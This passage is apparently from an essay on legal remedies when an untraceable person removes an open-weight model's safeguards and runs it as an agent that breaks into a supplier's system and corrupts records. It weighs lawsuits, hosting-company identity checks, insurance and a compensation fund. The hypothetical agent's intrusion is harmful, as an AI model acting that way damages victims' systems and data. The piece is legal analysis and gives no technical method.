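Insurance requirements don't help if the person running the agent ignores them and can't be traced. Suppose someone downloads an open-weight model, removes its safeguards and runs it as an agent on a server rented under a false name. The agent breaks into the supplier's system and corrupts the records.

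An American court would let the supplier sue an unnamed "John Doe" and then ask for orders requiring the hosting company and payment services to identify the operator. This sometimes works, but is much less likely to if the operator paid with stolen cards, worked through several countries or ran the model on their own machine.

The supplier might then look for someone else to sue. The model's developer is the obvious candidate, but whether an open-weight model counts as a product is unsettled, and the developer would blame whoever removed the safeguards. The liability disclaimer in an open license such as Apache 2.0 does not bind the supplier, which never accepted the license, but the supplier would still need a valid claim. The hosting company is a plausible defendant if it ignored repeated complaints about the server, but a much weaker one if it knew nothing.

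A law could make operators easier to trace, for example by requiring cloud companies to verify the identity of anyone renting large amounts of computing power. That requirement would do little to help trace the operators of agents that run on home computers, and more agents will run that way as models become more efficient.

For now, the supplier's best protection is its own insurance. This insurance usefully spreads the loss among potential victims, but it puts no pressure on the people creating the danger. A company that cannot afford cyber insurance bears the loss itself.

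Another possibility is a compensation fund. In the United Kingdom, the Motor Insurers' Bureau pays people injured by uninsured or untraced drivers, using money from motor insurers and so, indirectly, from everyone who buys a policy. A legislature could fund a similar scheme for AI agents with a levy on developers or on large purchases of computing power. Careful companies would object to paying for harm done by criminals they had never dealt with, and a developer that gives its model away may have no revenue to tax.

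Such a fund would also have to distinguish an attack by an AI agent from ordinary hacking, which can be very difficult when the victim has only its own server logs. The Motor Insurers' Bureau restricts claims for property damage by untraced drivers, partly because such claims are easy to fake. A fund for AI agents might reasonably start by covering only physical injuries, in which case the supplier would still get nothing.
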